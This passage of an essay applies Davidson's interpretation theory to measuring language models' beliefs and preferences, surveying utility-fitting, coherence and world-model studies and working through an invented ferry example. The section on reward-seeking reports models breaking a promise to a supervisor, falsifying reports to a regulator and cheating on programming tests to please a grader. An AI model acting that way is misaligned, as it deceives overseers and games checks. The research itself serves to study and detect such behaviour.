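Few wrong ways of recording preferences would produce this change. An agent who sorts the cards alphabetically or by politeness would leave "tomorrow is dry" where it was. The experiment also helps to show whose beliefs the observer has measured. If the secretary reads an email that her employer has not seen, and the calculated degree of belief changes, then the belief is hers. But the farmer who ranks sentences by rainfall also passes this test, because his mistake is not in his beliefs.

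The prediction depends on an assumption about how new information should change the farmer's beliefs, which Davidson's theory does not supply. He describes the theory as static, meaning that it covers an agent's beliefs and desires only at one time. Jeffrey and Levi worked on extending decision theory to cover how they should change. If the farmer's degree of belief in a dry day rises only to 0.7, the operation may still be sound, and he may just be slow to learn from barometers.

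For an observer who doesn't understand the language, the best evidence is what happens around the agent. One of Davidson's examples is the sentence "The coffee is ready". If an agent's calculated degree of belief in some sentence is high whenever the coffee is ready and low whenever it isn't, the observer has reason to translate it that way and to trust the operation. If no sentence's probability changes with anything the observer can perceive, the operation is probably wrong, however orderly the ranking. The observer should test the translation on different occasions from those he used to arrive at it.

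The observer may begin with a crude operation and improve it. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged temperature by touch, and valued thermometers because they roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers gave more regular results, so people came to trust them over their own hands. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to match teachers' opinions, but by 1955 they would trust a high score over three teachers who thought the child stupid. An observer might start by noting whether the agent smiles at a piece of news. Once he has a good account of her beliefs and desires, he might discover that she smiles at bad news out of politeness, and correct his early records. But he may explain away every record that doesn't suit his account, so he also needs to test such corrections on new cases.

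### The interpreter's own standards

Davidson thought that measuring minds differs from measuring lengths in one way that no improvement in method would remove. In physics, he remarks, a mind is trying to make sense of something mindless, whereas in psychology "there is a brain at each end". People who measure lengths use numbers, and they agree about how numbers behave. An interpreter has to describe someone else's thoughts in his own sentences, and he chooses the ones that would make the other person reasonable, so his own idea of what is reasonable is part of the measuring instrument.

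The die with nonsense syllables illustrates this. After ZOJ had come up three times running, most of the students thought it less likely to come up next. Suppose two interpreters who don't know the students' language study a sentence that the students consider more probable after every run of ZOJ. One shares the students' feeling about runs and translates the sentence as "ZEJ will come up next". The other knows that past rolls don't affect the next one and looks for a sensible belief to have after such a run, perhaps "ZOJ has been coming up a lot". Both have followed the principle of charity, but they translate the sentence differently because they reason differently about dice.

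Observers might ask other people which way of reasoning is better, but they would have to interpret the answers, again relying on their own ideas of what is reasonable. Davidson concludes that nobody can check whether his norms are objectively correct by consulting others. In *What Thought Requires*, he limits the problem somewhat by saying that there are no agreed standards of rationality "at least" outside logic and decision theory. On that view, the observer's first three steps, from recording choices to calculating probabilities, are safer than the translation that follows. They are not entirely safe, because a person who stands by her choices in Allais's problem does not accept Jeffrey's averaging as a standard.

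*Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* draws a related contrast between its field and most natural sciences, which can start from observations that different people agree on and build up to unobservable quantities from there. Davidson's interpreters also share some observations, since both can see which card a student picks, whatever they think of his reasoning. So they can settle some of their disagreements by testing predictions. If the sentence means "ZEJ will come up next", the student should bet on ZEJ when he gives the sentence a high probability. If it means that ZOJ has been coming up a lot, he should give it the same probability when he has only read a list of past throws and knows that the die will not roll again. The interpreter who shares the students' feeling about runs can have the better translation without being right about dice. If two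 translations lead to the same predictions everywhere, the interpreters can appeal only to their own views of what it is reasonable to think.

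## What the choices of language models and other trained agents have shown

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In some ways it is an ideal subject for Davidson's procedure. An experimenter can ask it thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so it doesn't get tired or remember its earlier answers. It also uses the experimenter's language, so the experimenter doesn't have to work out which of its words means "not". It is less clear whether its answers express settled preferences, or beliefs that guide anything else it does.

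### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones questions roughly like Davidson's. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They presented two at a time as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order.

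This is close to recording which sentence an agent prefers to be true. The wording presents the outcomes as things someone might observe, not things the model could bring about, which is how Jeffrey's theory needs them to be read. But the question is as ambiguous for a model as for a person, and the answer might also reflect what a helpful assistant ought to say. A language model has no use for a kayak, so it may also be answering for an imagined person who would use one.

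Models sometimes answer the same question differently, and Mazeika and colleagues used this to measure how much more a model wants one outcome than another. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome (its desirability, in the terms used so far) as varying from one occasion to the next. The values of outcome x form a bell curve with average μx and spread σx, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The chance that it picks x over y is then

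P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the language model picks x 84 per cent of the time. If they differ by 2, it does so 98 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and spreads that best match the recorded choices, and the researchers then test them on pairs that the computer did not use. The fitted utilities predicted these choices better for larger models.

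Davidson and Marschak had the same idea in the 1950s, and here too it gives little information about pairs for which the answer never varies. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons and had fitted averages close together, because the answers for those pairs are the most informative.

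The fitted utilities contain more information than a ranking because the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. The two observers of the woman who wanted a vegetable plot agreed on her ranking but not on the relative sizes of the gaps. If she sometimes wavered, the frequencies of her choices could show which observer was right about the gaps, and therefore about her probabilities. But this assumes that wavering follows a bell curve. A different curve would give different gaps from the same choices.

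### Circles and lotteries

To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely a model was to choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the probability was below 1 per cent, whereas Davidson and Marschak's students chose in a circle about 10 per cent of the time. But the students had harder choices, because their bets were similar in value, while the models' outcomes included some as different as a kayak and an asteroid. Transitivity is also weak evidence that the choices express preferences, since a ranking by likelihood or familiarity would be transitive too.

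The tests with lotteries are more demanding. The researchers added outcomes such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, found the utility of each from the models' choices, and compared it with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer for larger models. This is like Ramsey's search for midpoints, except that the experimenter tells the subject the chances. It therefore tests whether a model's utilities average properly and whether the model uses the chances it reads, but it doesn't measure any belief the model already had.

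Other lotteries left the chances unstated. For example, the researchers compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with a weighted average of the utilities of victories by individual candidates. Jeffrey's desirability axiom requires the two to match if the weights are the model's own probabilities for each candidate, given that a Democrat wins. The match was again better for larger models.

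A match of this kind narrows the model's possible probabilities but doesn't determine them. Suppose victories by three Democratic candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a model, and a Democratic victory is worth 1.25. The candidates' probabilities, given a Democratic victory, could be 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, since both give that average. An observer could distinguish these by also measuring the value of "the first or the second candidate wins". If that were worth 1⅔, the first candidate's probability would have to be twice the second's, and only 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would fit.

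Another experiment gives some evidence about beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones, and assigned chances of getting from each start to each end. One start might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The larger the model, the closer the utilities of the starting situations came to what they would be if the model valued them as means to the endings. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic chances, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. So the models' utilities seem to reflect ordinary expectations about what leads to what, though the test compares only one set of chances with another.

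The observer would also have to place "you do not receive a kayak" and a tautology on the scale to calculate a degree of belief with Davidson's formula. If the model is imagining a person, the result would be that person's chance of getting a kayak.

### When the answers change with the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested sometimes chose the same letter regardless of which outcome it labeled. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. The researchers concluded that a model uses a fixed letter to express indifference when it has to choose. They averaged over the two orders, which turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 split. The fitted utilities then predicted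 new choices better.

Experimenters tested for indifference in a similar way in 1954, when an extra cent was enough to change a student's choice. The test here was much cruder because its steps were thousands of dollars. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders for $3,500 and a car, it would be treating both $3,000 and $3,500 as equal to the car, although it would presumably take $3,500 over $3,000. A model that gives the same letter in both orders may therefore be unable to compare the two options finely, rather than value them equally.

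The researchers also asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software tasks. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. They separately asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is useful evidence because the models answered freely instead of picking a letter.

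*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability. The researchers gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its words. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

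Khan and colleagues then asked the models to compare 600 pairs of job application letters. The two letters in each pair were rewritten from the same original to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model for an explanation before its rating changed some preferences considerably. For three of the six pairs of values, preferences also depended on whether the prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

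Davidson's method starts from which sentences an agent prefers to be true, and neither task measures quite that. Agreeing with a survey statement is closer to holding it true, and preferring one letter to another is not the same as preferring a sentence to be true. The difference between the two studies may also be smaller than it seems. Utilities for outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid can remain highly correlated even if many similar outcomes swap ranks. The letters in each pair had much the same content, so the models may have been nearly indifferent between them.

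The two groups disagree about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked it to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people in different countries. They calculated exchange rates from its answers and concluded that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues compared the same countries, but had GPT-4o answer on a scale from strong preference for one option to strong preference for the other. It again favoured some countries when the scale had four points and no neutral answer, but when the scale had a fifth point for "no preference", it chose that point for every pair.

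Khan and colleagues conclude from this that the answers depend largely on how the question is asked. But a neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either, because GPT-4o may have learned that this is the proper answer about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so the studies don't measure exactly the same thing. It would help to have GPT-4o choose between saving ten lives in one country and one in another, with the neutral answer still available. If it valued all lives equally, it would save the ten, so answering "no preference" would mean it was avoiding the question.

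### Whether a model's stated probabilities fit together

Since language models can answer in numbers, an experimenter can also ask them directly how likely something is. The experimenter can then check whether the answers obey the laws of probability, though this method measures neither preferences nor choices. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys these laws exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, at odds set by those probabilities, that guarantees the bettor a profit.

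Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models this way. They showed each model a company's daily share returns for the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 questions, and the model answered each in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two together. Someone could buy bets on the separate ranges for 0.7833, sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167, and keep the 0.0334 difference whatever the share price did.

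Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In the example, the stake is three units, so the profit per unit is about 0.011. They prove that this measure also equals the smallest change that would make all the probabilities coherent, so the model could have been coherent by changing each answer by at most 1.1 percentage points.

The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average profit of 0.002, so it needed changes of about 0.2 percentage points. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199, so it needed changes of about 20 percentage points. The models' forecasts differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

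In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's answers depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Adding an irrelevant note to the question usually made the answers less coherent. The worst notes, in which the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was about 70 per cent, increased incoherence roughly tenfold. The model gave 95 per cent of its answers identically in all five repetitions, so chance variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. When the researchers asked all 14 questions together, nearly all the incoherence disappeared.

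That last result could mean that the model has coherent beliefs but needs a reminder to use them. It could also mean that the model adjusts its answers to add up when it sees all the ranges at once. Separate questions are a better test of whether a model already had a coherent opinion. Andrews and Sarkar caution that their measure describes a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs.

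Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, places such tests in a longer series. In 2023, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson showed that language models trained on artificial data became more coherent when they trained further on their own output. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found systematic incoherence in several families of models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) separates three requirements: different descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, an event should get at least as high a probability as any narrower event it includes, and the probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 1. The first requirement matters most for Davidson, because his observer starts from sentences.

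In all these tests, the researchers calculated bets but never offered them to the models. A model might state that an event is 40 per cent likely and still pay 45p for a ticket that wins £1 if it happens. To test this, an experimenter would have to offer the tickets in separate conversations and record which ones the model buys. But a model that buys at 45p might assign the event a higher probability than it stated, or it might tend to accept offers. It is also unclear what a pound is worth to a language model, so the experimenter would have to measure its desires as well, as Ramsey did.

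Andrews proposes a test that deals with both unknowns at once. The experimenter asks a model to spend a budget on tickets that pay in different circumstances, then changes the prices and asks again. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs the same as one that pays £1 if it is dry, and the model buys more of the rain tickets. If extra money is worth less to the model the more it has, and worth the same in any weather, the model must think rain at least as likely as dry weather. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved exactly which patterns of purchases are consistent with some set of probabilities and some such way of valuing money. A model that passed would be acting as if it had definite beliefs, though not necessarily sensible ones. Andrews adds that the model should play one fixed role throughout each set of questions, because its answers as a weather forecaster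 need not agree with its answers in another role.

### Giving an agent a goal to find out what it expects

When an observer sets an agent's goal, the agent's choices can reveal what it expects to happen, because the goal is no longer a second unknown. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act on goals given as instructions.

In a simple version of their method, a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time. The observer doesn't know this figure and wants to recover it from the robot's behaviour. The observer tells the robot that it can succeed in either of two ways:

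- press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most k times
- press the green button, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open more than k times

Both outcomes count equally as success, so a competent robot presses the button for the more likely one. When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent, and the robot presses green. When k is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38 per cent, and it presses red. The observer raises k one step at a time and notes where the robot switches. For a robot that chooses perfectly, a switch at 7 means the chance of the hatch opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, a switch at 70 would narrow this range to between 0.694 and 0.704. The observer needs to see only which button the robot presses first.

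Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate, δ. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves every goal of this kind at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. If the true chance is p and the goal involves N pulls, the estimate k ÷ N is wrong by at most

√[p × (1 − p) ÷ (N × (1 − δ))]

For p = 0.7 and a hundred pulls, the limit is 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. Even a fairly unreliable agent therefore reveals a good deal if it can pursue long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the chances from an agent concerned only with the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

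They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 possible actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in this world, then used what they had learned to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices. For goals with 50 stages, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption behind the formula.

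Longer goals hardly helped the least experienced agents, whose average error was still 0.155 at a depth of 300, probably because they had learned the chances badly. Richens and colleagues compared the results with the true chances, so the reported errors include the agents' own mistakes as well as any mistakes in the measurement. Someone measuring beliefs would instead compare the results with what each agent had learned.

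The theorem, too, is about the world rather than beliefs. It shows that an agent can't be good at many long tasks unless its choices contain accurate information about what its actions lead to. Richens and colleagues contrast this with representation theorems such as Savage's, which might assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. They also give a version for beliefs. If the agent's choices are nearly the best possible given what it believes, the same procedure recovers the chances as the agent sees them, even if they are wrong.

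The agent would be equally satisfied with either kind of success, so its choice doesn't show which sentence it prefers to be true. It is choosing the likelier of two ways to get the same thing, as in Savage's comparison of rain and frost, so the leeway in Jeffrey's theory doesn't arise. The observer also states the goals in a formal language that the agent already follows, so the meanings of the words aren't in question.

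The method's weak point is its assumption that the agent has adopted the goal. If the robot dislikes the green button, it will switch too early, and the observer will underestimate the chance of the hatch opening. A language model that has hidden aims, or misreads a complicated instruction, could mislead an observer in the same way. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, though the estimates are less accurate.

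### Giving a model a belief to find out what it wants

The opposite approach is to give an agent a belief and infer its aims. Many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way may try to do what its developers want, or it may try to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

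In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then tends to write code the way it believes the grader likes, the original model was probably inclined to side with the grader.

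Telling the model about the grader in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and behave differently. The documents describe only what the grader and the users want, because a model that read about other models obeying the grader might just copy them.

The documents also need to describe the grader and someone else as wanting different things. In early trials, they described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred everyone else's. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership wanted to comply, and adopted the style. A model that follows the grader's preferences might similarly have assumed that users share them.

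Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers suspect that its training had not fully worked. Desires produced by brief training may also be shallower than those a model picks up in a long training run.

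They then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One test used two copies of the model. One had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

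| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more inclined to do whatever it thought the grader would reward.

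A bigger gap could also mean that the later version had absorbed the documents better, so the researchers looked at conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, these gaps changed little during training, while the gaps in favour of the grader grew. A general improvement in absorbing documents would probably have affected both. Reading either set of documents also had the unintended effect of making the early version break its promise less often, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty at length. Comparing the two copies cancels out shared effects like this one, but not effects that only one set had.

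Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one coding habit, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The larger increase in GPT-OSS-120B matched Redwood's earlier impression that it had learned to please the grader more strongly than Kimi K2.5 had.

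The method measures how a model acts when it holds certain beliefs, not which sentences it prefers to be true. It shows whose wishes influence the model more, among the parties the researchers included, but doesn't measure how much the model wants anything. It also works only if the model actually holds the beliefs. Models could often repeat what the documents said when asked directly, but did not always recall it while working on a task. Højmark and colleagues say that if a new model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether the model didn't care about the grader or the documents had failed to instill the belief.

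## Measuring a language model's beliefs step by step

Before trying to measure a language model's beliefs, an observer should ask whether it has any. Davidson discussed a version of this question in "Turing's Test" (1990), an essay in *Problems of Rationality*. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine can think by having someone question it through a keyboard and screen. Davidson objected that this gives the questioner too little evidence. If a machine answers in sensible English, some thought must lie behind its answers, but the thought could be the programmer's. The programmer may understand how the words relate to things but have given the machine only rules for relating words to other words.

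Davidson argued that the questioner has to watch the machine respond to things they can both perceive to find out what it means. The machine also needs the right history. Suppose a computer with a camera displays "That's a dog" whenever it faces a dog, but only because someone programmed it to. Davidson thought that if the computer has never had any experience of dogs, it doesn't mean *dog* by the word. He did not conclude that machines can't think. In another essay in the book, he denied that a computer storing a timetable knows when the flight to London leaves, because a creature needs a great many beliefs to have even one, and the computer doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week.

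Language models do much better on this last point, since they can answer questions about flights, London and Tuesdays. Their history is harder to judge. They learn the word "dog" from the writing of people who have met dogs, and many now take in photographs too. Davidson, who died in 2003, never had to decide whether such a history is enough. If it isn't, the method below might still produce numbers with an orderly pattern, but they would not be degrees of belief.

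Other sceptics argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so truth is irrelevant to what it does. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. A model may likewise predict text better if it keeps track of what is true. Some tasks do not reward accurate beliefs, so Levinstein and Herrmann think whether a model does this is largely an empirical question. Their reply does not address Davidson's doubt about meaning, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) sets such doubts aside.

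Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model that can describe its route through a simulated building may have beliefs about the building, or it may have learned patterns in how people write about routes. Researchers can also use a model's internal state to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it has just read is true. But Keeling and Street point out that this would also be possible if the model had desires that happened to line up with the truth.

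Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number per case could explain a model's answers to many different questions. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in a game of Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked 16 questions about each case, including a direct request for a probability, several practical decisions and some bets. They estimated the number from some of the answers, then used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using a second number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

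Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still refuse to call the number a belief. It is harder for an interpretationist to refuse, because interpretationists think that having beliefs is a matter of fitting an account of this kind. The result also means that a strong model's answers to quite different questions have something in common that is worth measuring.

### Setting up the questions

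In an invented example, an observer gives a model a page of sailing records and a weather forecast, and wants to know how likely the model thinks tomorrow's first ferry is to leave late.

The observer first makes the sentence precise by defining "late" as "more than ten minutes after the advertised time, or not at all". The observer also adds some sentences whose probabilities are easy to work out. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, so that "the ball drawn is purple" has a probability of 0.4. They proposed this for testing ways of reading a model's internal state, but it works equally well for testing measurements based on choices. If the model's choices imply a probability of 0.6 for purple, the observer needs to resolve the discrepancy before measuring the model's belief about the ferry.

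The model probably doesn't care when the ferry leaves, so the observer needs a contract that attaches a prize to a late departure. Joining the prize to the sentence with "or" would not create a bet. Under the ferry contract, a children's hospital receives £10,000 if the ferry leaves late. Under the box contract, the hospital receives the same amount if a ball drawn from a box is red. The box holds 100 balls, and k of them are red. The observer varies k and asks each time which contract the model would rather learn is in force. The model should prefer the ferry contract as long as it thinks a late ferry is more likely than a red ball.

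Because the prize is the same in both contracts, the observer doesn't need to know how much the model values it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a design that varies the amounts instead. To test whether a model's degree of belief is above 0.4, the design offers a choice between 100 for certain and 250 if the event happens. It also presents the same choice as a bet and as insurance. This makes it easy to check whether the description affects the model's choice, but the design assumes that the model values 250 two and a half times as much as 100.

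Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs, since a model can't receive payment and may not care about money. Offering a donation instead partly meets this objection, especially if the observer really makes the donation. The observer should still check that the model prefers a guaranteed donation to none. The model should also know that someone chose the ferry contract at random. The contract then gives no evidence about what the ferry will do, so it makes no difference whether the observer asks what the model would like to learn or what it would like to bring about.

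The researcher asks each question in a new conversation for each order of the options. The effect of order varies between models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the answers to a survey question about interest in politics lowered the share of people choosing one of them by about 4.4 percentage points. The share fell by about 10.6 points for a Mistral model and by only 0.3 points for an OpenAI model.

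The observer also needs several wordings, because any single one may mislead the model. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, got an easy algebra problem wrong in its original wording but right in all seven rewordings. On a harder problem, seven rewordings produced four different answers.

Much stronger models have a milder form of this weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right four times each in only 85.8 per cent of groups. These figures don't isolate the effect of wording, because the variants can have different correct answers, many questions include pictures,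 and the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong. On groups without pictures, the best nine models scored between 83 and 97 per cent. Most groups with any failure had only one troublesome variant, so someone who tried only one wording could easily miss the problem or mistake it for the model's opinion.

Some questions serve only as checks. The model should prefer a contract that pays if the ferry "leaves late or does not leave late" to every box with fewer than 100 red balls. If it doesn't, it is misreading the contracts or choosing for some other reason. A contract on "it is not the case that the ferry does not leave late" should give the same result as one on "the ferry leaves late".

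### Repeating the questions and fitting a curve

A model's answers can vary because software picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the more likely words. Keeling and Street warn that temperature can distort any measure based on how often a model gives an answer. Suppose a model chooses the ferry contract 80 per cent of the time at the usual temperature of 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, and the share rises to 94 per cent. Raising it to 2 instead reduces the odds to 2 to 1, and the share falls to 67 per cent.

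However, an even split stays even at any temperature. This is a good reason to look for the number of red balls at which the model switches, rather than read a degree of belief directly from how often it chooses the ferry. The argument strictly holds only for one wording in one order, when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, temperature also affects the reasoning. Keeling and Street suggest that the least distorting settings are a temperature of 1 and no restriction on which words the software may pick.

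To find the switch, the observer can fit a curve that Smolin and Wilder use for decisions of this kind. Write L(q) for the log-odds of a probability q, which is the natural logarithm of q ÷ (1 − q). Then

chance of choosing the ferry contract = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

x = a + b × [L(p) − L(k/100)]

Here p is the model's degree of belief that the ferry will be late, and b measures how sharply its choices respond to a difference in chances. The number a measures any liking for the ferry contract apart from its chance of paying. The model switches where x is 0, which is where L(k/100) = L(p) + a/b. The observer therefore can't tell from one series of choices whether the model expects a late ferry or just likes ferry contracts. To tell these apart, the observer needs a second series, with a contract that pays if the ferry does not leave late.

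### When the two readings don't add up

In the invented example, the observer asks about each box 40 times, using both orders and several wordings. The model chooses the ferry contract 25 times when the box has 60 red balls, 21 times when it has 62, 19 times when it has 63 and 12 times when it has 66. Its majority choice switches between 62 and 63 red balls, so its degree of belief appears to be about 0.62. The second decimal place is uncertain, because chance alone can easily move a count near 20 by three in either direction, which here corresponds to between one and two balls.

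If the model assigns a probability of 62 per cent to the ferry leaving late, it should assign 38 per cent to the ferry not leaving late. It should therefore switch at about 38 red balls when offered the contract that pays if the ferry does not leave late. Suppose it switches at 55 instead. The two readings then add up to 117 per cent, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent, so at least one reading is wrong.

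The quickest check is to add up the readings separately for each order. If they add up to 1.17 only because of answers in which the ferry contract came first, position is the likely cause. If both orders give about the same total, position is probably not the cause.

Next, the observer checks whether the wording allows both contracts to pay. If the second contract said "on time" and the model applied a looser standard to that phrase, a ferry that left 12 minutes after the advertised time could count as both late and on time. A contract that pays only if the ferry is both would then have some value to the model, and a reading of 0.17 for it would explain the whole excess. In the example, the second contract uses the exact negation, and the model gives the contract for both no chance of paying.

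The observer then replaces the ferry with a fair coin. The model switches at 58 or 59 red balls when the contract pays on heads, and does the same for tails. It can't think each side of a coin 58 per cent likely, so it seems to favour any contract over drawing from the box. Perhaps the box reminds it of gambling. If this liking is equally strong for all contracts, the two ferry readings reveal the underlying belief:

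late: L(0.62) = 0.49 = L(p) + a/b

not late: L(0.55) = 0.20 = −L(p) + a/b

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives L(p) = 0.145, so p, the model's probability that the ferry is late, is about 0.54.

This correction needs to be tested on choices that were not used to make it. For a contract that pays only if both the ferry does not leave late and the coin lands heads, the corrected probability is 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23. Allowing for the model's dislike of the box, the observer predicts that it will switch at about 30 red balls. Someone who accepted the original 0.62 would calculate 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19 and expect a switch at 19. A switch near 30 would support the correction. The observer could also replace the box with something less like gambling, such as the last two digits of a parcel number, and check whether the two ferry readings come out near 0.54 and 0.46.

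If the readings for both sides of the coin had been 0.5, the problem would be in how the model evaluates the ferry. It may give more weight to the forecast when asked about a late ferry, and more to the ferry's good record when asked about a punctual one. The observer could then justify reporting only a range, from 0.45 (1 − 0.55) to 0.62.

### Difficulties peculiar to models

Smolin and Wilder tested how much reasoning changes an answer. They had two models reason about each case five times without stating a probability. They then continued from each piece of reasoning several times, asking for a number each time. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had started from. The same model can therefore arrive at different beliefs in different conversations.

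The observer must choose which of these beliefs to measure. To measure what the model thinks after considering the records once, the observer should save its reasoning and ask about all the contracts from that point, each in a separate copy of the conversation. If the two ferry readings now add up to 1, the earlier excess came from comparing different lines of thought. To measure what the model usually concludes, the observer should start afresh each time and report the average and the spread. The observer must also keep the amount of reasoning the same throughout. When Kelly and colleagues raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of question groups it solved reliably rose from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent.

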